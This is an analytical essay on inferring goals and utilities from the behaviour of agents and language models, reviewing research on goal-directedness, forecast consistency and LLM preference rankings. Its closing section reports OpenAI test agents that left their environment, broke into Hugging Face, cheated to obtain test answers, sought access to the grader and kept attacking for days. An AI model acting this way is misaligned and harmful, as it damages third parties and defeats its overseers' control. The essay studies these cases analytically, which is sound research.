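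More data can sometimes reduce the remaining ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to recover a reward function, up to a constant, from behavior under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Their result applies to agents that also get some benefit from acting randomly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the strong assumptions under which experiments can identify a goal, including full observability and optimal behavior, and describes them as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Even when these assumptions hold, the researcher has to supply the states on which the reward is defined.

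### A stone that craves cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the definition on some odd cases. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random gets the mouse as much cheese as any other behavior would. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so its behavior is again indistinguishable from optimal cheese-seeking, which raises the question of whether the stone has the goal of getting cheese.

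The 2024 paper already rules out both examples. It proves that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't affect, by the same reasoning that rules out the constant function. The score also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of available moves, so if the stone has only one "move", its maximum score is ln 1 = 0.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this result may resolve the case of the stone. They object in a footnote that zero is also the highest score anything can get in a grid without cheese, so all behaviors there are equally goal-directed toward cheese. This is true but does little to weaken the measure, because the score measures evidence, and nothing a mouse does in a grid without cheese is evidence about its interest in cheese.

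A third example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The proposition doesn't strictly cover this case, because it requires that no causal path lead from the move to the utility, and an observer might well draw one. But the proof still works. If every move leads to the same utility, the best prediction is a coin toss and the score is zero. If the observer also records how long the mouse took to fall in, the moves may have different utilities, and a mouse that holds out as long as possible can get a high score. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the verdict depends on how the observer sets up the problem.

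They also add a second mouse and argue that the calculation becomes intractable when each mouse's best move depends on the other's. This is a real difficulty if both are adapting to each other. But if the second mouse follows a fixed policy, an observer can treat it as part of the first one's environment.

Their more serious objection concerns how finely to describe a goal, and none of the propositions resolves it. The mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the grid, "gets cheese" and "gets something yellow" earn the same score. The observer can separate these two goals by putting white cheese on one side and a yellow sponge on the other. But that settles only one question, and she had to think of it first, as she did with the delivery robot's porch.

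She could instead try to find the goal inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they take as a sign that goals are not directly encoded. This is weak evidence, because the classifier may be at fault, as they admit, and reading raw weights is only one crude way to look inside a network.

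They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. This conclusion is closer to the view they criticize than their title implies, because MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the evidence that a set of variables provides. Two observers will get the same number if they agree on the variables, the family of utility functions and the policy, but they may not agree on the variables.

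### Goals or reflexes?

An earlier method compares a goal-based explanation with a rival explanation rather than with a uniform guess. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) let a triangle move around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Under the "agent" explanation, the triangle is trying, with occasional mistakes, to reach one of the balloons. Under the "device" explanation, it reacts to whatever is in front of it and to its own last move. The researchers gave the two explanations equal prior probability, then used Bayes' rule to update on the triangle's path. This method is formally related to Fernandez's suggestion to prefer the shorter accurate prediction.

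Their published likelihoods imply the following odds:

| Path | Favored explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

These verdicts agree with common sense, but they depend on the experimenters' list of four goals. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. With the original list, the odds favored the device explanation by about a trillion to one. When the experimenters allowed an agent to change its goal along the way, the odds favored the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one. The list did not include avoiding walls, and a triangle that followed the walls counted as a device,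 although the experimenters acknowledge that it is tempting to say it wants to avoid them.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) considers the case without a list, where an observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs to a system. An attribution consists of an imagined environment and a signal for success, and it is permissible if the system's policy maximises the chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. Every system has some permissible attribution. Every deterministic policy is also the only optimal policy for some imagined environment, such as one in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. A policy that acts at random can't be uniquely optimal, since each of the deterministic policies it mixes would do just as well.

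They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for tests like the one with the balloons. The challenge is fair if the test checks only whether some goal fits the behavior. A Bayesian test can meet it by giving contrived goals a low prior probability, but then the prior determines which goals count, as the list of balloons did before. McGregor and colleagues concede that their own framework cannot rank one attribution above another.

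Their framework also shows that an observer can't separate an agent's beliefs from its goals. Suppose an agent's first move succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes it to room X. If the move fails, the agent ends up in room Y, which looks the same. In X another success would require action A, and in Y a first success requires action B. Since only the first success counts, the agent should choose B. An observer who overlooked that rule would think the agent was sure of being in Y, when the probability is only 0.1. An observer made the same mistake about Jones's car tickets.

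### Where the agent ends

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw a general conclusion from problems of this kind. They argue that nobody can measure a system's agency except relative to a *reference frame*, by which they mean a set of prior choices. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue it. Then they argue that each of these properties depends on a choice:

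- The boundary of a learning system could include a whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer puts in her model.
- A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Some further principle has to exclude such goals.
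- A policy that reacts to its inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the observer regards the policy as one fixed rule.

The boundary matters for outcome spaces because MEG avoids triviality by excluding the system's own actions from the outcome, and what counts as an action depends on where the system ends. If the system is everything within the delivery robot's casing, a flash of its lamp is one of its actions. If the system is only the network, its action is the signal to the lamp, and the flash is an event in the world. An observer who then includes the lamp among her world states can find a goal in any pattern of flashes.

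The argument that agency depends on a frame is convincing, though Abel and colleagues offer no formal definition of a frame and no proof. Their further claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is less secure. Measurements of speed also depend on a frame, but physicists can convert them from one frame to another, and some frames are plainly better for a given job. Abel and colleagues leave open whether a principle such as predictive power could select a frame for agency. If one could, the choice would depend on argument and evidence. A coherence argument would still have to justify its choice of frame, since the axioms don't specify one.

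### Can the agent supply the states?

It would be better if the observer could infer the right states from the agent. A result in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to make this possible. The paper proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment, and anyone who can query the policy can extract that model.

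Suppose that the delivery robot accepts goals as instructions, and that an observer wants to know how often the bridge is dry. She tells the robot to try the bridge ten times and lets it choose between two goals, that the bridge is dry at most r times or that it is dry more than r times. The robot's first action must show which goal it has chosen. If the bridge is dry with probability 0.8, the robot should choose "more than 7" when r is 7, because that comes true 68% of the time, and "at most 8" when r is 8, because that comes true 62% of the time. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.8.

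The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let δ be the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible, and let n be the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence that it can handle this well. The error in an estimated probability P is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0, this is about 0.06. In a test environment with 20 states and five actions, the method worked well on average even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The method can't work on an agent that only optimizes for the next step, because such an agent can be optimal without knowing the probabilities.

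*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and don't observe everything, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. But if all states look alike to an agent, its policy can't reveal the probabilities of moving between them.

Unlike Savage's theorem, this one needs no axioms of rationality and no ranking of acts that nobody could perform. But it assumes the environment's states and actions, and defines every goal in terms of them. The observer recovers the probabilities of moving between states that she has already listed. If her list doesn't distinguish damp parcels from dry ones, she can't set a goal about dampness, and the extracted model won't include it. Richens and colleagues also describe a version that recovers the agent's own view of the world, right or wrong,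 assuming the agent acts nearly optimally by that view. The result is still a table of probabilities for the same list of states.

The theorem does let the observer check whether the robot can make a distinction, once she has thought of it. If the robot reliably delivers dry parcels when she asks for dry ones and damp parcels when she asks for damp ones, it must be able to tell the two apart. That would help anyone who wanted to follow Jeffrey and Bolker and include in the state space the distinctions the agent makes. But the robot shows this ability while pursuing goals that someone else gave it. When nobody has asked for either kind of parcel, it may have no preference between them, even if it can tell them apart.

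## A language model's bets and preferences: sentences as outcomes

With a language model, an experimenter can write the outcome space herself, as a list of sentences. She can ask the model how likely a sentence is to come true, or which of two sentences it would prefer to be true, and test the answers against the axioms. But she still has to decide which sentences describe the same outcome, and find out whether the model's answers are related to its behavior.

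### A book against a forecaster

Suppose a language model gives a candidate a 0.6 chance of winning an election. Asked separately, it gives a 0.5 chance that the candidate won't win. A bookmaker who treats these numbers as prices the model would accept can sell it two tickets:

| | Price | Payout if the candidate wins | Payout if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on a win | $0.60 | $1 | $0 |
| Ticket against a win | $0.50 | $0 | $1 |
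| Both | $1.10 | $1 | $1 |

The model loses ten cents either way. If its prices never changed, the bookmaker could sell it any number of pairs and win without limit. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore treat the forecasts as the opening prices of a market maker that adjusts its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from q to p receives log(p/q) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. The size of the inconsistency is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. For an event with forecast f and its negation with forecast g, it is

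−2 · log( √(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g) )

With f = 0.6 and g = 0.5, the sum in the outer brackets is 0.995 and the profit is about one cent. The trader earns it by moving the price of a win to 0.5505 and the price of the negation to 0.4495. If the candidate wins, she loses 8.61 cents on the first market and gains 9.62 on the second. If not, she gains 11.66 cents on the first and loses 10.65 on the second. The forecasts 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but they allow a profit of 5.7 cents because the measure gives more weight to errors in probabilities near 0 and 1.

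Paleka and colleagues applied this measure to ten rules of probability. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, and counted any guaranteed profit of at least one cent as a violation. For each rule, most models answered 200 sets of questions from prediction websites and 300 sets from news articles. The results for o1-mini include these:

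| Rule | Violations, website questions | Violations, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of one question get the same forecast | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

These models are from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Among the models tested, more consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. The correlation between average violation and forecasting error was 0.62 on website questions and 0.49 on news questions.

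Yet making a forecaster more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent with each other. The system became more consistent on the rule used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules. A forecaster can also satisfy the first two rules in the table by answering 50% to every question.

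### One event or two?

The book against the forecaster assumes that exactly one of the two tickets will pay. Suppose the model takes "the candidate wins" to mean getting the most votes and "the candidate doesn't win" to mean not taking office. It might give a probability of 0.5 to a clear win, 0.4 to a clear loss, and 0.1 to a case in which the candidate gets the most votes but someone else takes office. The two forecasts are then 0.6 and 0.5, which are coherent. If the tickets followed the same definitions, both would pay in the disputed case, and $1.10 would be a fair price for the pair.

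Paleka and colleagues took care to prevent this. Each question came with detailed rules for settling it, GPT-4o wrote the related questions, and a language model then rejected pairs that weren't true negations. One question, for example, was whether SpaceX would land people on Mars before 2030, and its rules required at least one of them to go outside on the surface. A negation written from the title alone would have left out a landing in which nobody leaves the ship.

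These precautions settle what the questions mean to people. A model's forecasts could still reflect a different reading, but the people who use them would have little reason to accept that as an excuse. An observer can also remove every violation between paraphrases by counting each wording as a separate event, just as she could remove Maurice's cycle by labeling his options. Users would have little reason to accept this either, because rewording a question doesn't change who wins an election.

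The model itself may not lose anything, since it buys no tickets and nothing in the experiment suggests that it prefers having more money. Someone who bet on its forecasts would bear the loss, so it is the users and developers who have a reason to correct it.

Asking a model for probabilities directly avoids the distortion Savage warned about, which arises when a prize is worth more in some circumstances than in others. But the probabilities it states may have no connection with its decisions.

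### Stated probabilities and medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for that connection in four diagnostic tasks. Two used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's statistical models of children with fever and of crying children. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. In one conversation, they gave the model a description of a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same description and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

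If the stated probability sums up everything the model believes about the illness, the model's decisions should give no further information about who is ill. Suppose the model states 30% for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 40 of the 100, and 20 of those are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. The stated probability is right on average, but the decisions separate a group with a 50% rate of illness from one with a 17% rate, so some information affected the decisions without affecting the stated probability.

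All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Using the decision as well as the stated probability to predict illness reduced the error by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama. As the stated probability rises, choices should shift toward actions that are better for ill patients. They did so in nine combinations. Six more were consistent with a weaker form of this rule, and one, Llama on fever, violated it.

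Yamin and colleagues allowed any utility function over the action and the patient's true condition, including ones that don't favor correct diagnoses. They also allowed some randomness in the choices. But they didn't let utility depend on the rest of the patient's description. They point out that without this restriction, any behavior would fit some utility function, as in Shah's construction.

The restriction also affects how to interpret a failure. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease more readily in older patients because it treats a missed diagnosis as worse for them. Heart disease is also more common in older patients, so the model's decisions will contain information that its stated probability leaves out, even if it reports its belief honestly. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can distinguish such a preference from an unstated belief by observing choices, and they count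 it as belief. That is a sensible convention for a hospital that wants to know what the stated probability leaves out. An observer who included the patient's age in the outcome might instead conclude that the model had reported its beliefs correctly.

### Five hundred sentences

Preferences allow a much wider range of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 sentences about possible states of the world. In some, the model, addressed as "you", receives a kayak, receives $500,000 or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's. Others describe global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers showed each model two sentences at a time, labeled A and B, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer with a letter. They tested 18 open-weight models and five proprietary ones, usually asking about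 each pair ten times in each order.

A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they fitted a *random utility model*, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and its utility on a given occasion comes from a bell curve with that average and variance. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

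where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose that a kayak has an average utility of 0, a horse 1 and an apartment 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model will then choose the horse over the kayak 84% of the time and the apartment over the kayak 98% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. More capable models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly selected triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each pairwise choice were a coin toss.

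The researchers also added lotteries to the list, some with explicit probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery, as they did for every other sentence, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's possible results. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models.

In other cases, the model had to supply the probabilities itself. "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" covers several possible winners. Suppose that, if a Democrat wins, the model considers one candidate 60% likely and another 40% likely, and that their victories have utilities of 2 and −1. The general sentence should then have a utility of 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · (−1) = 0.8. Here too, the gap was smaller for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.68 between the gap and the exam score. Jeffrey's formula likewise sets the value of a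 coarse outcome equal to its conditional expected value. This is some evidence that capable models value coarse descriptions consistently with finer ones, at least when the experimenter has chosen both sets of descriptions.

Two further tests concerned means and ends. The first used 20 small scenarios in which one of two starting situations made a good ending more likely. The larger models' utilities for the starting situations were closer to the values implied by the likely endings, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. The second test asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

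### Why the fit isn't trivial

Shah's construction doesn't explain these results. The researchers wrote the 500 outcomes before they saw the answers, and each outcome appears in many questions. The random utility model has to fit 124,750 possible pairs with 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. It also has to predict choices that weren't used to fit it.

The result is less impressive than those figures make it seem, because many of the comparisons are easy. A model that has learned what people generally like will rank $500,000 above $10, and both above an asteroid impact. A ranking based on a good summary of what people write about such outcomes would also be transitive. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and they suggest that shared training data may be the reason.

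They argue that the utilities are more than a description of the network's answers, because they could predict the utilities from its internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. This shows that the network contains information about the ranking. By itself, it doesn't show that the network uses this information when it isn't answering questions of this kind.

It is also somewhat unclear what the models were ranking. A sentence such as "a thousand people from this country are saved from terminal illness" leaves out many details, which the model may fill in. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about a later experiment, reports that the models it covers also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists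 and Muslims far above Christians.

One possible explanation is that the model reads the sentence about Africa as news that treatment has reached people who would otherwise have gone without it. The outcome would then include access to treatment as well as a number of lives and a nationality. An experimenter could test this by stating that everyone involved has the same access to medicine. This explanation seems unlikely to account for the gap between Americans and Japanese, and it doesn't explain the preference for atheists over Christians.

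### Always answering "A"

If small changes to a question changed the ranking, they could undermine all of this. Mazeika and colleagues put their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software tasks. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated throughout, which suggests that the ranking as a whole is stable. But because the list includes such extreme outcomes, the correlation could be high even if many outcomes of similar value switched places.

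The order of the options had a clearer effect. When the choice was between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model answers "A" to express indifference when the question doesn't offer indifference as an answer. They average the two orders, which turns such a pair into a 50–50 choice. Averaging made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting other choices.

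Indifference is a plausible explanation, but at least two others fit the model's answers at the three amounts. The model might attach a small value to choosing the first option, so that "car, listed first" is a different outcome from "car, listed second". Or it might have a preferential gap, like Thornley's person with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Savage's bonus would help test this, because an indifferent model should switch to the money in both orders if the offer rises from $3,000 to $3,001. If it keeps answering "A" from $2,500 to $3,500, it isn't simply indifferent. The jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large to distinguish these explanations.

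Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, take a stricter view of order effects. They had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks, listed in random order, and then carry out the chosen task. In one experiment, which used Quora-style questions as tasks, cycles were rarer in more capable models (correlation −0.67). Excluding the six models that most strongly favored one position weakened the correlation to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment, which used professional tasks from various industries, the correlation was only −0.25 after similar exclusions.

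Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model. They argue that a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from a bias toward one position or from an inconsistent utility function. That claim is too strong. If a model is indifferent between all the tasks, always answers "A", and sees each pair once in random order, a quarter of the triples will look like cycles, even though complete indifference breaks no axiom. An experimenter needs to present each pair in both orders before calling a cycle incoherent.

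### Cycles that remain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, showed every pair in both orders and used four wordings and random labels. Seven open-weight models compared 50 jokes, 50 people whom a self-driving car might have to sacrifice, the populations of 50 cities, and the half-lives of 50 isotopes.

Chawla and colleagues tested for *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it should choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition by more than chance would allow. Differences in wording and position can't fully explain this, because every combination still showed significant violations when they looked only at answers to one wording in one order.

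They present this as evidence against fitting a single noisy ranking, as Mazeika and colleagues do. But such a ranking guarantees strong stochastic transitivity only if every outcome is equally noisy, and *Utility Engineering* allows the variance to differ between outcomes. Suppose x and y both have an average utility of 2 and z has an average of 0, with variances of 8.5 for x and 0.5 for y and z. Under the formula, x beats y half the time, y beats z 98% of the time, and x beats z only 75% of the time. One fixed ranking of averages can therefore violate strong stochastic transitivity.

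It can't produce a cycle of majority choices, but Chawla and colleagues found such cycles too. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete to spare a male executive, and the executive to spare an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman to spare the athlete.

They suggest that such a model contains several rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. Suppose that it uses each of these a third of the time:

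- athlete, executive, old woman
- executive, old woman, athlete
- old woman, athlete, executive

Two of the three rankings put the athlete above the executive, two put the executive above the old woman, and two put the old woman above the athlete. Every ranking is transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Voting theorists have known about this pattern for centuries.

A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' answers better than a single ranking. On the self-driving car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.57 for human respondents. The method becomes less reliable at around five rankings. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings come from the many people whose writing and feedback went into training.

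That account works less well for the factual questions. Four of the seven models needed about two or more rankings for the populations of cities, which have only one correct order. The mixture of rankings there probably reflects patchy knowledge, and some of the mixture in moral questions may have a similarly mundane cause. Chawla and colleagues also mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that different pairs bring out different features. A model might decide between the athlete and the executive by social status, between the executive and the old woman by sex, and between the old woman and the athlete by age. It would then be more like Maurice, because it would have a reason for each choice, and its preferences would form a cycle only if the alternatives don't count as part of the outcome.

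An experimenter could learn more by making the comparisons within one conversation. If the model keeps the same ranking throughout, no trader can exploit the cycle in that conversation, and a single fitted utility function will misdescribe the preferences each user encounters. If the model draws a new ranking for every answer, a trader could exploit it in the usual way, provided the model cared about what it was giving up.

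Numerical answers raise similar problems. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models to judge what a person would pay for various items. If a model judges that the person would pay $90 for one jacket and $70 for another, it should also judge that she would pay $20 to exchange the second for the first. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize such judgments. Their comparison assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her before and after a purchase, which is reasonable for jackets but less so for houses. The models were also judging the person's preferences rather than stating their own, so the inconsistency is in their picture of her.

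### From answers to actions

None of this establishes that a model will work toward the outcomes it ranks highly, as a coherence argument requires.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares a model's general principles with its choices in detailed scenarios. According to Wang and colleagues, a model first judged whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, then decided whether to divert a trolley in a case with those numbers and in a variant where diverting it would kill two. A model that accepts the principle but does not divert the trolley may be inconsistent, or it may be responding to a detail of the scenario, such as having to do the killing itself. Wang and colleagues object that the scenario is just as hypothetical as the principle, so the experiment compares two kinds of statement.

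Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Picking 3 also brings a period of shutdown or human oversight, rated from 0 to 10 in length. An experimenter can vary the length to see when the model gives up the extra point. But the instructions state that the goal is to maximize points, so a model that always picks 3 could be indifferent to shutdown, or could dislike it but follow instructions anyway. If outcomes include whether the model obeyed, both kinds of model are coherent.

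Wang and colleagues made the choices more consequential by requiring the models to do the work. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a job when the job was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. All 20 models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

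These are real dispositions to act, although the actions are small. The researchers still had to choose the descriptions. Different models labeled the features of the questions somewhat differently, and Wang and colleagues warn that something correlated with the labels may drive the choices. For example, a model that seems to avoid "unwelcome truths" may be avoiding questions about relationships.

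The most direct test so far used the fitted utilities as incentives. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the procedure from *Utility Engineering* with seven models. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three language models judged the work without knowing which version had produced it.

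| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version | Clear effect, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The models could produce better work when prompted to, and the judges could recognize it. But offering a model an outcome it had ranked highly did not measurably improve its work. Bigger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. A promise to save 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

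The promise seems to have affected the models' work. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the judges preferred the resulting work to work from a prompt with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Training may have taught the models to hold back in such cases, which would not require them to rank outcomes.

A defender of the fitted utilities could say that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or didn't expect a better essay to change who won. Either explanation would make the results compatible with expected utility maximization. She could also say that "1,000 lives saved" and "1,000 lives saved if my essay wins" are different outcomes. That would keep the models coherent, but then the utilities fitted to the first sentence couldn't be used to predict how hard a model will work for the second.

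Other evidence is more mixed. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can't strategically pursue a misaligned goal unless its preferences influence its behavior. Zhou and Ackerman report that this study found models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving donation advice is close to answering the original question, since both ask the model to favor one thing over another. To write a better essay for the sake of a distant result, a model must treat the essay as a means to that result, and Zhou and Ackerman found no sign of that. They didn't test the most capable models, or long tasks that give an agent many chances to steer events toward an outcome it prefers.

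## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face: does training choose the outcomes?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this. They were looking for solutions to the test, ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, describing them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who called the incident "possibly the first of its kind".

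Experiments on stated preferences had found little sign that models work toward the outcomes they rank highly. These agents worked for days and overcame one obstacle after another, so they seem to have had a goal, though it is harder to say what it was.

### Four outcomes that usually coincide

"Finding a solution" could mean at least four things. In an ordinary test they go together, because an agent that solves the task as instructed also gets the answer and a good grade. They separate when the situation changes:

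| What the agent pursues | If it already has the answer, but got it by cheating | If it learns that nobody will grade the test |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task in the intended way | Keeps looking for the intended solution | Carries on as before |
| Having the answer, however obtained | Stops | Carries on until it has the answer |
| A high grade | Stops only if it expects the grader to accept the answer | Has no reason to go on |
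| Following the instructions | Would not have cheated | Carries on within the rules |

The first of these changes actually happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents had already gotten the correct answer by cheating, and that many of them kept attacking Hugging Face for days afterward. They had read about the test online and believed that the grader would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the continued attacks had no effect on their scores.

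Tasks that may have had no solution also helped separate the four outcomes. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the break-in.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, examined the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the instructions clearly allowed only the intended method, and that agents often acknowledged they were going beyond their task. The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at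 its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labeled the grader as the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

Of the four outcomes, a high grade fits this evidence best. It also explains why the agents' wasted effort wasn't incoherent. Submitting the answer at once would have been better with the real grader, but the grader the agents imagined would have failed them for it. Neither plan dominates the other, so the agents were wrong about the grader but didn't violate any axiom. One agent reasoned much as expected utility theory recommends. It considered a further trick but dropped the idea after estimating that the trick would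 help in less than 5% of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20%.

But wanting a high grade for oneself doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to find out something that might help the others. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed that the grader would reject its work anyway, so it had little to lose. Another had promised to take a similar risk, tried to put it off, and then apparently went ahead, citing fairness and the value to many other agents. Its decision is consistent both with maximizing the total number of passes, which is about results, and with keeping a promise, which is about the history.

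A useful test would have been to tell the agents that their work would go ungraded, but nobody seems to have done this. OpenAI did find that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. Anyone who attributes a fixed desire for high grades to the model has to explain this drop. The instructions may change what the model expects the grader to reward, or they may change what it pursues.

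### Yudkowsky's argument from training

Yudkowsky thinks that training does choose the outcomes, at least roughly. In a comment under Shah's post, he considers an agent that pays to trade fruit in a circle. Shah's construction makes this behavior optimal for some utility function over histories, but Yudkowsky argues that almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later results will penalize strategies that run in circles, so training will "crush out" the preferences behind them. He thinks evolution did much the same to animals. He also cites "Huggingface", presumably the July break-in. He thinks agents with arbitrary preferences about each local choice would have been too incoherent to get out.

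This argument has an advantage over the money pump in his 2019 essay because it doesn't require the agent to lose anything by its own standards. Training changes a network whether or not the network has a reason to change.

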